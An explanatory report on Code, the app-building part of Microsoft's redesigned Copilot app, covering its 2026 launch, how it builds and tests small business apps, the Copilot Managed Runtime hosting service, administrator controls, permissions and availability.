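# Code in Microsoft's Copilot app: what it builds, who can use it and how it relates to GitHub Copilot

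## The Copilot app of September 2026 and where Code fits in it

Code is the part of Microsoft's Copilot app where a person describes a small piece of software in ordinary language and Copilot builds it. Copilot is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, and the company wants people to use them for work in the Copilot app, where they can ask questions, hand over tasks, write documents and, with Code, make their own tools. Microsoft announced Code on 25 September 2026 as one of three main parts of a redesigned app. The other two are Home, where most everyday work starts, and Autopilot, an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) that keeps working after its user logs off. Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, introduced all three in a company blog post, *Introducing the new Copilot with Home, Code and Autopilot*. *Microsoft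 debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026) reprints much of that post.

Microsoft intends Code for people who do not program. Annie Pearl, the corporate vice president of Copilot, said it targets people other than software engineers and will grow more powerful over time (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*). Professional developers already have a separate Microsoft product, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and Spataro wrote in his post that he expects them to keep using it for their daily work.

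Most people could not try Home or Code on the day of the announcement. Microsoft was releasing them first through Frontier, its early-access program for Copilot features. Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) explains that an organisation has to sign up for the program. Code might therefore appear in the app at one company but not at another.

### Home, Code and Autopilot

The app opens on Home, which holds Chat, for quick questions, lookups and drafts, and Cowork, for whole tasks that a user hands over and gets back finished. Spataro's examples of Cowork tasks include replying to a request for proposals and preparing a briefing on a customer. Word, Excel and PowerPoint also run inside the app, reversing the older arrangement, in which Copilot ran inside them. A budget that Copilot drafts in Home is a real Excel workbook that colleagues can edit at the same time, and their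 changes carry over to the ordinary Excel program. Microsoft also plans to add a view called Today, which will gather the emails, meetings and tasks that a user has missed.

Code turns a description into working software, such as a tracker, a dashboard or a small app for a team. Office Watch gives the example of someone asking for a tracker of overdue invoices that takes its figures from the office's Excel sheet. Without Code, that person would have to write formulas or VBA, Microsoft Office's programming language.

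According to Spataro's post, as Gibson reprints it, Code runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. Web browsers impose similar limits, so a web page can let a visitor choose a photo to upload but cannot search the visitor's hard disk for one. People can also host what they make inside their organisation's *tenant*, its separate, administered space in Microsoft's cloud. An employee who signs in to Outlook with a work account and sees the company's address book is inside the company's tenant.

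The post also describes Code as having the same underlying technology as GitHub Copilot. Coding tools of this kind combine an AI model with a *harness*, software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. For example, if someone asks for the total of last month's invoices, the model writes a command that adds up a column in a spreadsheet. The model can't run the command itself, so the harness runs it and returns the figure, which the model uses in its answer.

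Autopilot is an agent for longer-running work. The user chooses its name, role and goals. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Microsoft hosts the agent in the cloud, with an identity, memory and workspace separate from the user's, and that colleagues can mention it in Teams or Outlook much as they would mention a person. Herrera lists the kinds of work Microsoft intends it for: project updates, tracking decisions and deadlines, reminding colleagues when something is due, and gathering material before a meeting. Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge of Copilot, told reporters that the autonomy and flexibility that make such an agent good also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

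The overdue invoices show how the parts of the app differ. In Chat, a manager could ask which invoices are late and read the answer. Cowork could turn the same figures into a finished report for the finance director. Autopilot could monitor the due dates and remind whoever is responsible for each customer. With Code, the manager would get a tracker that the whole team can open every Monday without asking Copilot again.

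Users may not have to know these distinctions for long. Spataro promises in his post that people will soon be able to state what they need and let Copilot send the request to Chat, Cowork or Code. If that works as Microsoft intends, some people will build an app without setting out to. For example, someone who asks for help with late invoices might get a tracker because Copilot selected that as the best way to help.

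### From the "super app" to the launch

Herrera recalls that before 2026 Microsoft sold a sprawling collection of Copilot products, which critics said confused customers. The company had one app for consumers, another for businesses, and GitHub Copilot for programmers. The first public report of a plan to combine them came on 29 May 2026, when Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with the project, reported that Microsoft was working on a single app for chat, Cowork, GitHub Copilot and an agent feature internally called Autopilot. The internal slogan was "Delivering one Copilot". Andreou, who had recently become head of Copilot, led the work, and one of his main tasks was to bring the consumer and business sides together.

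Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the plan a few days later at Build, its yearly developer conference. In the keynote on 2 June, he said that Chat, Cowork and Code would come together in one app that summer. He did not show the app, and GeekWire noted its absence after days of rumours and leaked screenshots. Bonifacic and Hardawar (2026) reported in their live blog, *Microsoft Build 2026*, that Nadella still urged the audience to clap for the coming "super app".

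Microsoft introduced the first version of what is now Autopilot at Build 2026, under the name Scout. At the time, Microsoft used "autopilots" to mean a whole class of long-running agents, of which Scout was the first. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft Build 2026 recap, from Windows to Copilot, all AI* (2026) describes Scout as an always-on agent that worked across Teams, Outlook and the desktop and used OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. In September, Microsoft renamed Scout Autopilot, after the class.

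On 29 July Nadella told financial analysts that the company was bringing the Copilot experiences together "this quarter", "including code, in one super app". The app would serve both consumers and businesses, according to The News International's report on the call, *What to expect from Microsoft's Copilot ‘super app’* (2026). The two older apps began to merge in mid-August. In *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*, Bishop (2026) described the transition as gradual and reported that Microsoft would also retire several features from 18 August, including Copilot Podcasts, Group Chat, Deep Research and Mico, an animated character in the voice mode. The existing Microsoft 365 app was renamed Microsoft Copilot, according to a Fortune (2026) report of 13 August.

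Nadella, Andreou and Charles Lamanna, another executive vice president, presented the finished design to corporate customers at the company's Redmond headquarters on 23 September. Spataro's post followed two days later. The announcement came a few days after the end of summer, when Nadella had promised it at Build, but before the end of the quarter, the date he gave in July. At that point, though, Home and Code had not yet reached even the early-access customers.

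In May and August, Fortune listed GitHub Copilot among the things the super app would contain. In September, Microsoft instead announced Code, which shares GitHub Copilot's technology but is meant for a different audience, and kept GitHub Copilot as a separate product for developers. The plan may have changed over the summer, or the early reports may have described it loosely.

Opinions also differ on whom the new app is for. In *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot*, Quickenden (2026) presents it as the end of the split between consumer and business apps. Herrera sees the launch as Microsoft retreating from the contest for consumers and "aiming its most capable technology at business customers". Both descriptions fit the facts. There is now one app with a free version, but full access requires a Microsoft subscription or a licence from an employer, and the examples in Spataro's post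 are almost all about work in companies.

### Why Microsoft added Code

In his post, Spataro explains Code by a change in what office workers produce. He describes knowledge work until now as producing files, such as documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. With Code, anyone can also create small, single-purpose solutions to get a job done. Learning to build them, Spataro wrote, is becoming "as basic a skill as writing a memo or modeling a budget".

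The claim has some merit, though the fourth product is older than the post suggests. People have made small tools in spreadsheets for decades, and an Excel file that adds up expenses and turns late claims red is already a modest application. *Low-code* products went further, letting people build software mainly from ready-made parts and formulas, with little programming. For example, someone can make a holiday-request form by dragging boxes for the name and dates onto a screen and writing one formula to count the days. Microsoft has long sold such a product, Power Apps. With Code, the user describes what they want, and Copilot chooses the approach and builds it.

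Unlike a memo, which has served its purpose once people have read it, a tracker continues to depend on the spreadsheet behind it. If somebody renames a column, the tracker may stop working or start giving wrong figures. Office Watch finds Microsoft's pitch appealing but warns that an office "could soon be full of homemade apps nobody maintains". It cites one analyst's advice that every published app should have a named owner and a review date.

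Spataro's account is also a sales argument, and the press gave a more commercial explanation. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft revamps Copilot with code generation, agentic AI tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Microsoft is racing to take Copilot beyond chat to increase adoption and compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Bishop (2026) put the same rivalry in the headline, *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*. OpenAI had released its own super app in July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been selling more to businesses, Microsoft's best customers.

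According to Herrera, Nadella wants the new app to win subscriptions and to keep newer AI companies from pushing Microsoft's Office products aside. The subscriber base is already large. Nadella told analysts in July that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version for work, had passed 30 million paid seats. But if employees get used to asking another company's assistant to draft their reports and build their trackers, they have less reason to open Word or Excel.

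Microsoft's advantage in this contest is that so many companies already keep their files, mail and staff accounts with it. This matters for Code because an invoice tracker is of little use until it can read the invoices. It also helps explain why the launch post dwells on sandboxes and tenants. Few office workers think about these, but at most companies an IT department decides whether employees can use Code. Pearl told Reuters that worries about security, compliance and governance had made it very hard for many organisations to bring in AI agents, and that Microsoft had built the new features with those worries in mind.

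Microsoft has another incentive, which Spataro doesn't mention when he talks about a fourth product. The company charges for Code by use, on top of the flat subscription, so each app an employee builds can bring in extra revenue, unlike a memo written in Word.

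## What Code builds and how it builds it

Microsoft began releasing Code to organisations in its Frontier program on 21 October 2026. Its blog post from that day, *Copilot Code*, gives the fullest description of how Code works. Independent accounts are rare, perhaps because few people had access. On 18 November, Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) still listed Code among the Copilot features that needed Frontier, an extra licence or both. In one independent account, Pasión por la tecnología's *Microsoft 365* (2026), the blogger Juan Carlos González Martín built an app with Code and published screenshots of the process.

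### From desktop widgets to team apps

People can keep a Code project on their own computer or publish it to Microsoft's cloud, where colleagues can open it. In his launch post, which Gibson reprints, Spataro names six kinds of output: desktop widgets, interactive dashboards, trackers, automations, workflows and cloud-hosted internal apps. These categories overlap, since a tracker that a whole team uses is also a cloud-hosted app and may contain an automation.

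A desktop widget is a small window that stays on the screen for quick reference, like the weather widget on a phone's home screen. Microsoft's example is a widget showing the numbers someone checks every morning. The company says people can later share the personal tools they make, but it doesn't explain how a widget would get onto a colleague's desktop.

An interactive dashboard puts figures and charts on one page and lets people explore them. Spataro also mentions testing outcomes, and Microsoft's longest example in October is a tool for this. In it, a business leader wants to close a revenue gap across several countries, but the relevant information is spread across Power BI (Microsoft's program for charts and reports), documents and what people said at meetings. Code combines this information in an application where the leader can try out investment decisions. For instance, raising the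 advertising budget for Brazil might immediately change the sales forecast on the screen. The leader can keep the project on one computer and refresh it when needed, or publish it for others.

A tracker lists items and the status of each, such as which invoices customers have paid. People usually edit a tracker as well as read it, so it has to save their changes somewhere. Saving them on one person's computer is fine for a private to-do list, but a team needs the published version so that everyone sees the same list.

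Microsoft gives the least detail about automations and workflows. An automation usually does a job without anyone starting it each time, and a workflow is a series of steps that may pass through several people, such as sending an expense claim from an employee to a manager and then to payroll. Microsoft's nearest example is an app that reduces a monthly process to a few clicks, so a person still has to operate it. In its October post, Microsoft doesn't explain what starts an automation or whether it keeps running when the user's computer is off. If it doesn't, it can't send a reminder during that time.

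A cloud-hosted internal app is a web page with working parts, such as forms and buttons, that employees open from their own computers. It runs on Copilot Managed Runtime, Microsoft's hosting service. According to Microsoft, anyone in the organisation who has permission to see the underlying data can use the app.

All of these descriptions come from Microsoft. In *Microsoft has begun rolling out Copilot Code for building apps*, Mangalam (2026) repeats much of the list as the company's pitch. González Martín's test covers only the last kind, a web app for colleagues to open in the cloud.

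### A request for a project tracker

*Code in M365 Copilot is here* (Quickenden, October 2026) suggests asking Code for "an interactive project tracker with status filters and email alerts". Quickenden doesn't show the result, so the following example is hypothetical. A manager's team of six is organising a conference. They have about thirty jobs to finish, from booking the hall to printing name badges, and the manager wants to see which ones are late.

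The manager opens the Code tab in the Copilot app, which runs on Windows, Mac and the web. According to Pasión por la tecnología, the manager can then pick one of Copilot's suggested prompts or write a specification, and can add any existing documents that describe what the app should do. A setting controls how much effort Code puts into the work. It starts at Medium, and higher levels use more Copilot Credits, the units in which Microsoft bills for Code.

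Quickenden's one sentence may be enough to get an app, but it leaves most of the decisions to Copilot. The manager would do better to make a few of them first.

| Part of the request | What the manager should specify | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| "Project" | Whether one entry is the whole conference or a single job, and what to record about it | The tracker has one line, "Conference", with nowhere to list the thirty jobs |
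| "Status" | The exact choices, such as not started, in progress, blocked and done | Copilot offers only "open" and "closed", so a job that is waiting for a supplier looks the same as one that nobody has begun |
| "Filters" | Whether a filter changes one person's view or everyone's | Someone filters for blocked jobs, and the other jobs vanish from the whole team's screens |
| "Email alerts" | What triggers an alert, who receives it and how often | All six people get an email whenever anyone changes anything |
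| "I can use" | Whether the rest of the team will use the tracker too | Copilot builds a tool for the manager's computer that nobody else can open |

The last row is based on Quickenden's request for an app "I can use". A person would probably guess that a project tracker is for a team, and Copilot might too, but Quickenden doesn't specify this in the request.

### From the request to a working preview

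Microsoft says Copilot asks clarifying questions before it builds and looks through the user's emails, meetings, documents and chats for requirements missing from the request. It might ask the manager which people should get the alerts. It might also find a chat in which the team agreed that any job without a signed contract counts as blocked, and add that rule to the tracker.

These questions help only when Copilot detects that something is unclear. For example, it might treat a job due on Friday as late from Friday morning, while the team counts it as late from Monday. If Copilot doesn't detect the ambiguity, it won't ask about it, and the manager will find out when somebody complains about an early reminder.

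Next, Copilot chooses an approach. Spataro doesn't say what this involves, but for any small tool somebody has to decide what form it takes, where it runs and where it stores information. The audience affects these decisions. According to Microsoft, when an app is meant for sharing, Copilot builds it on Copilot Managed Runtime so that publishing it later takes no separate work. The manager should therefore mention the team in the first request. Microsoft says people can start with a personal tool and share it once it is ready for others, but it doesn't describe what has to change in the tool when they do.

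Then Copilot writes the program. González Martín's app consisted of quite a few files in TypeScript, a programming language often used for web applications. In the conference tracker, one file might draw the list of jobs on the screen and another might decide which jobs are late. González Martín could watch the app take shape as Code worked.

The program also has to run before anyone can tell whether it works. It runs in the sandbox, whose limits are useful because nobody has checked the code yet. Suppose Copilot writes a routine to clear finished jobs from the tracker, but by mistake the routine deletes every file it can find. On an unprotected computer, the manager could lose years of work, but if the sandbox gives the routine access only to the tracker's own files, the manager loses only a tracker that Copilot can rebuild.

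A sandbox can't prevent mistakes in what the program is allowed to do. If the tracker is allowed to send email, a faulty rule can send all six people the same reminder every minute without breaking the sandbox's limits. Spataro doesn't list what the sandbox blocks. The boundary is even less clear because Microsoft says in its October post that users can also work with files and tools on their own computers, but doesn't explain which of these Code can reach or whether Code asks for permission first.

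The manager can now try the preview and ask for changes in ordinary language, such as "don't send alerts for jobs that are done". Microsoft says people can add charts, rules and new data sources without starting over. González Martín also describes reviewing the result and refining it further with Code. But each change may break something that worked before. If the manager asks for a fifth status, "cancelled", the list may display it correctly while the alerts still treat cancelled jobs as unfinished. The manager therefore needs to test the alerts again after changing the statuses.

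### Seeing and moving the code

People can use Code without looking at the program it writes. They can also open the files and edit them directly, or use the *terminal*, a window for typing commands to the computer. For example, a user could type a command to search all the tracker's files for the word "overdue".

Even someone who doesn't program might find the files useful. The rule for late jobs could be as short as `dueDate < today`, which makes a job late the day after its due date. Changing it to `dueDate <= today` would make the job late on the due date itself. A manager who wonders why reminders arrive a day early could ask Copilot to find and explain the line responsible. But most people would never read all the files to find such a mistake, and Microsoft doesn't expect them to.

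Microsoft says users can also take a project outside the Copilot app by connecting it to a new or existing *repository* on GitHub, the website where many programmers store their code and a history of every change. They can then open a *draft pull request*, a proposed set of changes that others can review before anyone accepts it. If the company wanted to use the conference tracker for all its events, the manager could hand it to the IT department this way. The developers would start from the existing code and could use their own tools, including GitHub Copilot.

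Quickenden notes that people don't need a GitHub account to use Code. That is convenient for a manager who only wants a tracker, but in its October post Microsoft describes only GitHub as a way to move a project out of Code. The post doesn't mention a button for downloading the whole project as an ordinary folder, or what happens to the tracker's data when the code moves. A repository normally holds the program, and the list of thirty jobs may well be stored somewhere else.

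### Where the tracker gets its information

According to Spataro's launch post, Code draws on Microsoft IQ, a set of services that give Copilot an organisation's data and context. One of them, Work IQ, covers material such as emails, meetings, documents and chats.

Finding the right material is difficult because there is so much of it. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, reports that Microsoft 365 customers together add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion new files each week. He argues that access to this information isn't enough, since an AI model also has to identify what matters for the task. He says Work IQ solves this problem but offers no test results. In the conference example, the team might have three versions of its schedule, including a forgotten one from March. If Copilot builds the tracker from that version, the app will work but show the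 wrong dates.

Copilot can use work data in two ways, and Microsoft's description doesn't clearly distinguish them. Copilot can read the schedule once, while building the tracker, and copy the dates over. Or the finished tracker can keep reading the schedule, so that a date changed there also changes in the tracker. Microsoft promises "live data" in its business leader example, which suggests a lasting connection. It also says people can refresh a project on their own computer as needed, which suggests that some projects update only when the user asks. The manager can find out which kind the tracker is by changing one date in the schedule and checking the tracker again.

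Email alerts require the tracker to send messages, whereas Microsoft describes Work IQ as a way for Copilot to read and use information. Quickenden's sample prompt depends on this being possible, and it may well be, since Microsoft lists automations among the things Code can build. But Microsoft's October post includes no example of a Code app sending email, and González Martín doesn't report one either. The manager would also want to know whose name appears on the reminders, because if they all seem to come from the manager personally, colleagues will reply to the manager.

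The other source of data is *plugins*, add-ons that connect Copilot to other programs and services. Spataro said at launch that plugins "sync automatically" with Code. He didn't elaborate, but presumably a plugin that a company has already added to Copilot is also available in Code. If the conference team kept its supplier contracts in another company's program, a plugin for that program might let the tracker show which suppliers had signed.

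Microsoft clarified Code's connections somewhat over the autumn. In September, Spataro promised Microsoft IQ and plugins without naming any system that Code could reach. When the release to Frontier customers began in October, Microsoft listed emails, meetings, documents, chats and "connected sources", gave an example that included tables from Power BI, and described the links to local files and GitHub. In November, Spataro announced new Copilot plugins for sales, service, finance and legal teams. His September remark about syncing implies that they should work in Code too, though he didn't specifically say so then.

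### Testing the tracker before sharing it

The manager now has a tracker that looks right. Quickenden's next step is to validate the app before sharing it with coworkers. González Martín's walkthrough goes from reviewing and refining the result to publishing it, and doesn't describe errors or tests. Microsoft's October post mentions quality reviews mainly for larger projects that engineers have joined. That leaves the person who asked for a small team's tracker to do most of the checking.

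Copilot may catch some faults itself. In coding tools of this kind, the harness can return error messages to the model, which then tries to fix the problem. If the tracker crashes when a job has no due date, the crash produces an error that the harness can return. But if the program sends the badge reminder to the person who booked the hall, there is no error, because the code ran as written. Only someone who knows the team can see that this is wrong.

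No programming is necessary to find many of these mistakes. For the conference tracker, the manager could try the following:

- Create a job that is due tomorrow, with the manager's own address as the contact. One reminder should arrive at the agreed time.
- Mark the job as done. The reminders should stop.
- Create a job without a due date. The tracker should still list it and shouldn't call it late.
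- Filter for blocked jobs and compare the result with the team's existing list.
- Ask a colleague to change a status while the manager has the tracker open. The change should appear for both of them, and neither person's filter should affect the other's view.

The manager should run the first two tests with a single address before adding the rest of the team. Otherwise, a mistake in the alerts will reach six people, who may start ignoring the emails before the tracker is in use.

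Testing with a colleague can also reveal access problems that the person who built the tracker would miss, because the builder usually has access to all the files behind it. Suppose the conference tracker also shows what each job costs, using figures from a budget that only managers can open. Microsoft requires people to have permission to see the underlying data before they can use an app. An assistant without access to the budget might see the tracker with the costs missing or be unable to open it. Microsoft doesn't say which in its October post. The manager could avoid the problem by leaving the costs out or moving them to a separate app for managers.

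Publishing is simple by comparison. González Martín published the finished app to Copilot Managed Runtime from within Code and could then share it.

### Choosing between Chat, Cowork and Code

In this example, the manager already knew to use Code to build a tracker. Quickenden and González Martín both tell readers to open the Code tab themselves. With the automatic routing that Spataro promised at launch, people wouldn't have to make that choice.

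Microsoft carried out part of that plan on 17 November, when it released Home to all its customers. Home has one box for every request, and a feature called Auto decides which AI model to use and how much effort to spend, balancing quality, speed and cost. Auto may also recommend moving a complex task from Chat to Cowork, and transfers it if the user agrees. Spataro mentions no other move between modes when he explains Auto. Code was not yet on general release, which he expected "in the coming weeks".

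Adding Code may be harder than adding Cowork was, because Cowork can also build apps. *Build business apps with Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio* (Cunningham, 2026) presented that ability in September, two weeks before Microsoft announced Code. In November, Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* listed Cowork, Code and Copilot Studio as places where people turn ideas into working apps. Copilot could plausibly send the conference tracker to either Cowork or Code. Spataro said only that Copilot would pick whichever was right for the job.

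A wrong choice could waste time and money. A manager who types "help me keep track of the conference" may want a list of late jobs for this afternoon's meeting, not an app that somebody has to test and maintain. Another manager could type the same words, need a tracker for the next six months and get a report that is out of date by Friday. Auto asks the user before it moves a task to Cowork. If Microsoft does the same for Code, both managers will have a chance to clarify what they want before Copilot starts building.

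## Copilot Managed Runtime: where the apps run and who controls them

Copilot Managed Runtime is Microsoft's service for running published apps on its own computers, so all six people on the team can use the conference tracker even when the manager's laptop is closed. The service also connects each app to the company's staff accounts, data and IT controls.

Microsoft released the service as a public preview in September 2026. On 17 November it declared it generally available, meaning ready for ordinary use, and began rolling it out to customers. By early December Microsoft's product roadmap also listed it as available. The hosting service left preview before Code did, although some of its newer features are still in preview.

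### What an app needs besides its code

In September, Cunningham, who runs Copilot Studio and Power Apps at Microsoft, wrote that besides being generated, an app has to connect to company data, run securely and give the IT department some control over it. Niiranen (2026), a consultant on Microsoft's low-code products, agrees in *Copilot as a platform* that the need is real. Niiranen describes Microsoft's first app-building features in Copilot as little more than demos, but thinks the company has now built something sensible behind them.

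The table shows what the conference tracker needs and what the hosting service offers. Its sources are Microsoft's November announcement and Pasión por la tecnología's walkthrough of the administrators' controls.

| Need | Why the tracker needs it | What the service offers |
|---|---|---|
| A server | The tracker has to work when the manager's laptop is off | Microsoft runs the servers and adds capacity as use grows |
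| Sign-in | Only the team should get in | Employees sign in with their work accounts |
| Access to data | The tracker has to read the conference schedule | Connections to other systems, within limits that the IT department sets |
| Storage | The list of thirty jobs has to survive when everyone closes the page | Connections to two existing Microsoft products, and a third option in preview |
| Versions | The manager has to be able to change the tracker without breaking it for the team | A history of the code, and a live version that stays up during changes |
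| An off switch | Somebody has to be able to stop a faulty tracker while the manager is on holiday | Administrators can block an app |

The two existing storage products are SharePoint, where many companies keep shared files and lists, and Dataverse, a database for business apps. The newer option uses Fabric, Microsoft's data platform, and gives an app a place for its own records. Microsoft's example is a product launch tracker, which has to store owners, dates and status updates, much like the conference tracker. In November the Fabric option was in preview for Frontier customers.

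### Publishing the tracker

Microsoft treats building, previewing and deploying an app as separate steps. The manager can try the tracker in a preview, and the team gets it only when the manager deploys it.

According to a notice that Microsoft (2026) sent administrators on 8 September and updated on 13 October, new apps made in Cowork and Copilot Studio go into a personal *environment*, a separate container with its own rules about data and sharing. Each person who builds apps gets one. This separation makes it less likely that a mistake in the manager's tracker will affect an app in the finance department. The notice doesn't cover Code, but González Martín later found apps from Code, Cowork and Copilot Studio in the same section of the administrators' website, so similar rules may apply to all three.

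Once the tracker is live, colleagues sign in through Entra, the Microsoft identity service many of them already use to open Outlook or Teams. The tracker therefore doesn't need its own list of passwords. If someone leaves the company and the IT department disables their work account, they should lose access to the tracker along with their email.

Signing in proves only who someone is. The manager also has to decide which colleagues can open the tracker, and the options depend on the tool. Microsoft's *Migrate apps created from Power Apps Vibe* (2026), a guide for people leaving an older app builder, compares Cowork with Copilot Studio:

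- An app from Cowork has a link that works for people in the organisation who can use Microsoft 365 Copilot. If someone forwards the link, the tracker could reach far more than six people. A temporary worker without Copilot, on the other hand, might not be able to open it.
- In Copilot Studio, the maker shares the app with particular people or groups.

The guide doesn't say which method Code uses. The manager can find out by sending the link to a colleague outside the team and asking whether it opens.

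According to the guide, IT administrators can restrict sharing further by capping the number of people who may use an app and forbidding certain kinds of sharing, such as links or invitations to guests and whole groups. For Copilot Studio, they can also turn app building off completely or allow it only for certain *security groups*, lists of employees that IT departments use to give out access. A company could, for example, let its events staff build apps before offering the feature to anyone who handles medical records.

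### Whose permissions the tracker uses

Suppose the manager has the tracker show costs from the managers-only budget file. When an assistant opens the tracker, it has to request those figures from the file. The request would be denied if the tracker used the assistant's account, but if it used the manager's account, the assistant would see figures they couldn't open directly.

Microsoft's October description of Code says that people need permission to see the underlying data, which suggests that the tracker would use the assistant's account. But in November Microsoft wrote that connections give "the app" access to the data it needs, within boundaries set by IT. That could describe either arrangement. The notice to administrators says that apps follow the organisation's existing data and security policies, but it doesn't say whose account they use.

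Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* gives a clearer rule for Cowork, which can open only the files and emails that its user can already open. That rule protects the budget while an assistant works in Cowork, but it doesn't settle what happens when the assistant opens an app the manager made.

The answer may also depend on the data source. An old database with a single shared password can't apply different permissions to the assistant and the manager. If Copilot copied the costs into the tracker while building it, the permissions on the original budget file wouldn't protect the copy.

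A manager can test this safely by putting an invented number in a spreadsheet that nobody else can open and connecting the tracker to it. If a colleague then sees the number in the tracker, the budget isn't safe there either. Even if the colleague doesn't see it, the manager should repeat the test for any other kind of data source the tracker uses.

Company information reaches an app in two ways. Work IQ helps while Copilot is building the app. In an earlier post about Copilot Studio, Pasión por la tecnología describes it as adding context to the user's request. The finished app gets data through *connectors*, ready-made links to other systems, and Microsoft allows only those that the organisation's policies permit. For example, Work IQ might supply the team's rule that an unsigned contract blocks a job, but the tracker would need a connector to wherever the company keeps its contracts to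 check each morning which ones have been signed. If the IT department has blocked that connector, the tracker can't check the contracts, even if it contains the right rule.

### Changing an app that people are using

Two weeks before the conference, the manager wants to add a "cancelled" status to the tracker, which the team still needs. Microsoft says that a published app stays live while its maker edits the code, and that the maker promotes the changes when they are ready. The team can therefore keep using the old version while the manager works on the new status.

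The service does this with Git, a program that records each set of changes to a project's files, who made it and when, so programmers can return to an earlier version if something breaks. According to *One environment only* (Niiranen, 2026), each app's code sits in a Git repository, which either Microsoft or the organisation hosts. Microsoft says that companies using GitHub Enterprise, GitHub's version for large organisations, can connect their own repositories. They can then require a developer to review the manager's changes before the team gets them, as they would for other software.

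Git keeps earlier versions of the code, but usually not of the data. If the new version had a bug that deleted every cancelled job from the list, going back to last week's code would fix the bug but wouldn't bring back the jobs. The team would need a backup of the list to recover them. It is also unclear how a manager who has never used Git would return to an earlier version, or whether they could ask Copilot to do it.

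IT departments often guard against this danger with a separate test environment, filled with invented data, where a new version can fail without hurting anyone. In October, Microsoft said that people who rebuilt their apps in Cowork or Copilot Studio couldn't yet move them to a test or production environment. If that is also true for Code, the draft and the live tracker might use the same list of jobs. The manager should check this before testing a button that deletes things, for example by changing a harmless job in the preview and seeing whether it also changes in the live tracker.

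### What administrators can see and block

Administrators manage the apps in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where many IT departments already manage staff accounts and licences. On 29 November Pasión por la tecnología published one of the few independent accounts of these controls. González Martín found a section for apps from Code, Cowork and Copilot Studio that opens with the number of apps and the most used ones. From there, an administrator can:

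- open a full list of apps and look at the details of each one
- block an app
- set alerts for events in the apps, give each alert a level of severity and check whether any have gone off
- see which connectors are available and decide which ones people may use

The same settings cover MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools and data through a common standard.

In a large company, an IT department without such a list might learn about the conference tracker only when it fails. The list shows administrators that the tracker exists and whether it is among the most used apps, in which case many people would notice if it stopped. Microsoft also says the service keeps audit logs, which an organisation can consult to reconstruct what happened.

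González Martín's tour suggests that IT departments will need at least two places to manage these apps, although Microsoft promises "one place to see and govern every app" in its November announcement. People define the groups of environments in Power Platform, the family of products that includes Power Apps, and the detailed rules on permitted connectors are in its separate admin center. An administrator who has never used Power Platform may therefore have to learn it once colleagues start building apps in Copilot.

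Microsoft describes the list as a view of the apps that teams have published, so it may not include a widget that someone keeps on their own computer. Administrators also can't use the list to check whether an app's output is correct. For example, a tracker that wrongly marks late jobs as "on time" will look as healthy there as one that works.

### When the conference ends or the manager leaves

When nobody needs the tracker after the conference, an administrator could block it, but blocking an app isn't the same as deleting it, so the code and the list of jobs may still exist. Microsoft says that when people rebuild an app from the older tool, their data stays in Dataverse or SharePoint and the new app connects to it. A SharePoint list would therefore probably outlast the tracker too. The team could reuse the list next year, but if it includes speakers' passport numbers, which the team needed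 for booking flights, someone has to remember to delete them.

It is harder to say what happens if the manager leaves while the team still needs the tracker. The app runs on Microsoft's servers, so it doesn't depend on the manager's laptop. But if it uses the manager's account to read the schedule, it could stop updating when the IT department closes that account. The manager's apps may also be in a personal environment that colleagues can't edit. The notice to administrators explains how Microsoft assigns people to these environments, but not who takes over when someone leaves.

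Microsoft has dealt with this problem for agents made in Agent Builder. Topedia's *Copilot Agent Builder supports multiple agent owners and a redesigned sharing experience* explains that previously only an agent's creator could manage it, so responsibility could become unclear when that person left. Now several people can own the same agent, with equal rights to edit and share it. It isn't clear whether apps on Copilot Managed Runtime can also have several owners.

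Until a company knows the answer, it can prepare for the manager's departure. If the code is in the company's own GitHub repository, developers can still access it after the manager leaves. The team can keep its jobs in a shared SharePoint list that a second person also manages. That person should try to change and republish the tracker while the manager is still there to help. If they can't, the team still has time to ask the IT department for another arrangement.

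### Apps made with other tools

Copilot Managed Runtime also hosts apps made outside Code. Microsoft lists Cowork, Copilot Studio, GitHub Copilot, VS Code (a code editor) and other companies' tools as sources. In Cowork, people can keep an app to themselves or publish it across the organisation (Quickenden, 2026, *How to Build an App in Copilot Cowork*). Copilot Studio can also display apps a person has made elsewhere. These include apps from Code and Cowork, according to Pasión por la tecnología, so the manager could also find the conference tracker there.

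For apps built with outside tools, Microsoft offers a *software development kit* (ready-made code for connecting an app to the service) and a *command line* (for controlling the service with typed instructions). A developer could build a better conference tracker in a favourite tool, use the kit to connect it to the service and host it there alongside the manager's version. The IT department could then manage both the same way, and the team wouldn't need new accounts.

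Microsoft is extending the command line to Copilot Studio agents and workflows. Developers can create these on their own computers and then publish them to Copilot Studio. This was in public preview in November.

Niiranen thinks Microsoft's real aim is to make Copilot the place where companies run apps built with other firms' AI tools. Microsoft's November announcement supports this. In it, a co-founder of Manus, which makes an AI agent that can build apps, says that apps built with Manus "will run" in a customer's Microsoft environment and follow its existing security policies. Niiranen also sees a financial motive, because Microsoft wants customers to use more of the services it bills by use. If many companies run apps this way, Microsoft could earn money from an employee's app even when a competitor's AI wrote it.

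## Who can use Code and what it costs

In early December 2026, most employees couldn't use Code at work. Microsoft offered it only to organisations in its Frontier program whose IT departments also had to switch it on, and those organisations paid for their employees' use. On 4 December, Microsoft opened a separate preview for individuals, but only for people in the United States and Canada who test early versions of Windows.

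### From the announcement to early December

Microsoft missed its first date for Code and has promised a wide release twice without naming a day.

- 25 September: Spataro's launch post, reprinted by Gibson, promised Code to Frontier customers at the end of the month, "with broad availability in the coming weeks". Subscribers to Microsoft 365 Premium and Pro would get a preview later in the year.
- 19 October: Quickenden wrote that the Code tab was reaching Frontier users, and advised readers to check with their IT department.
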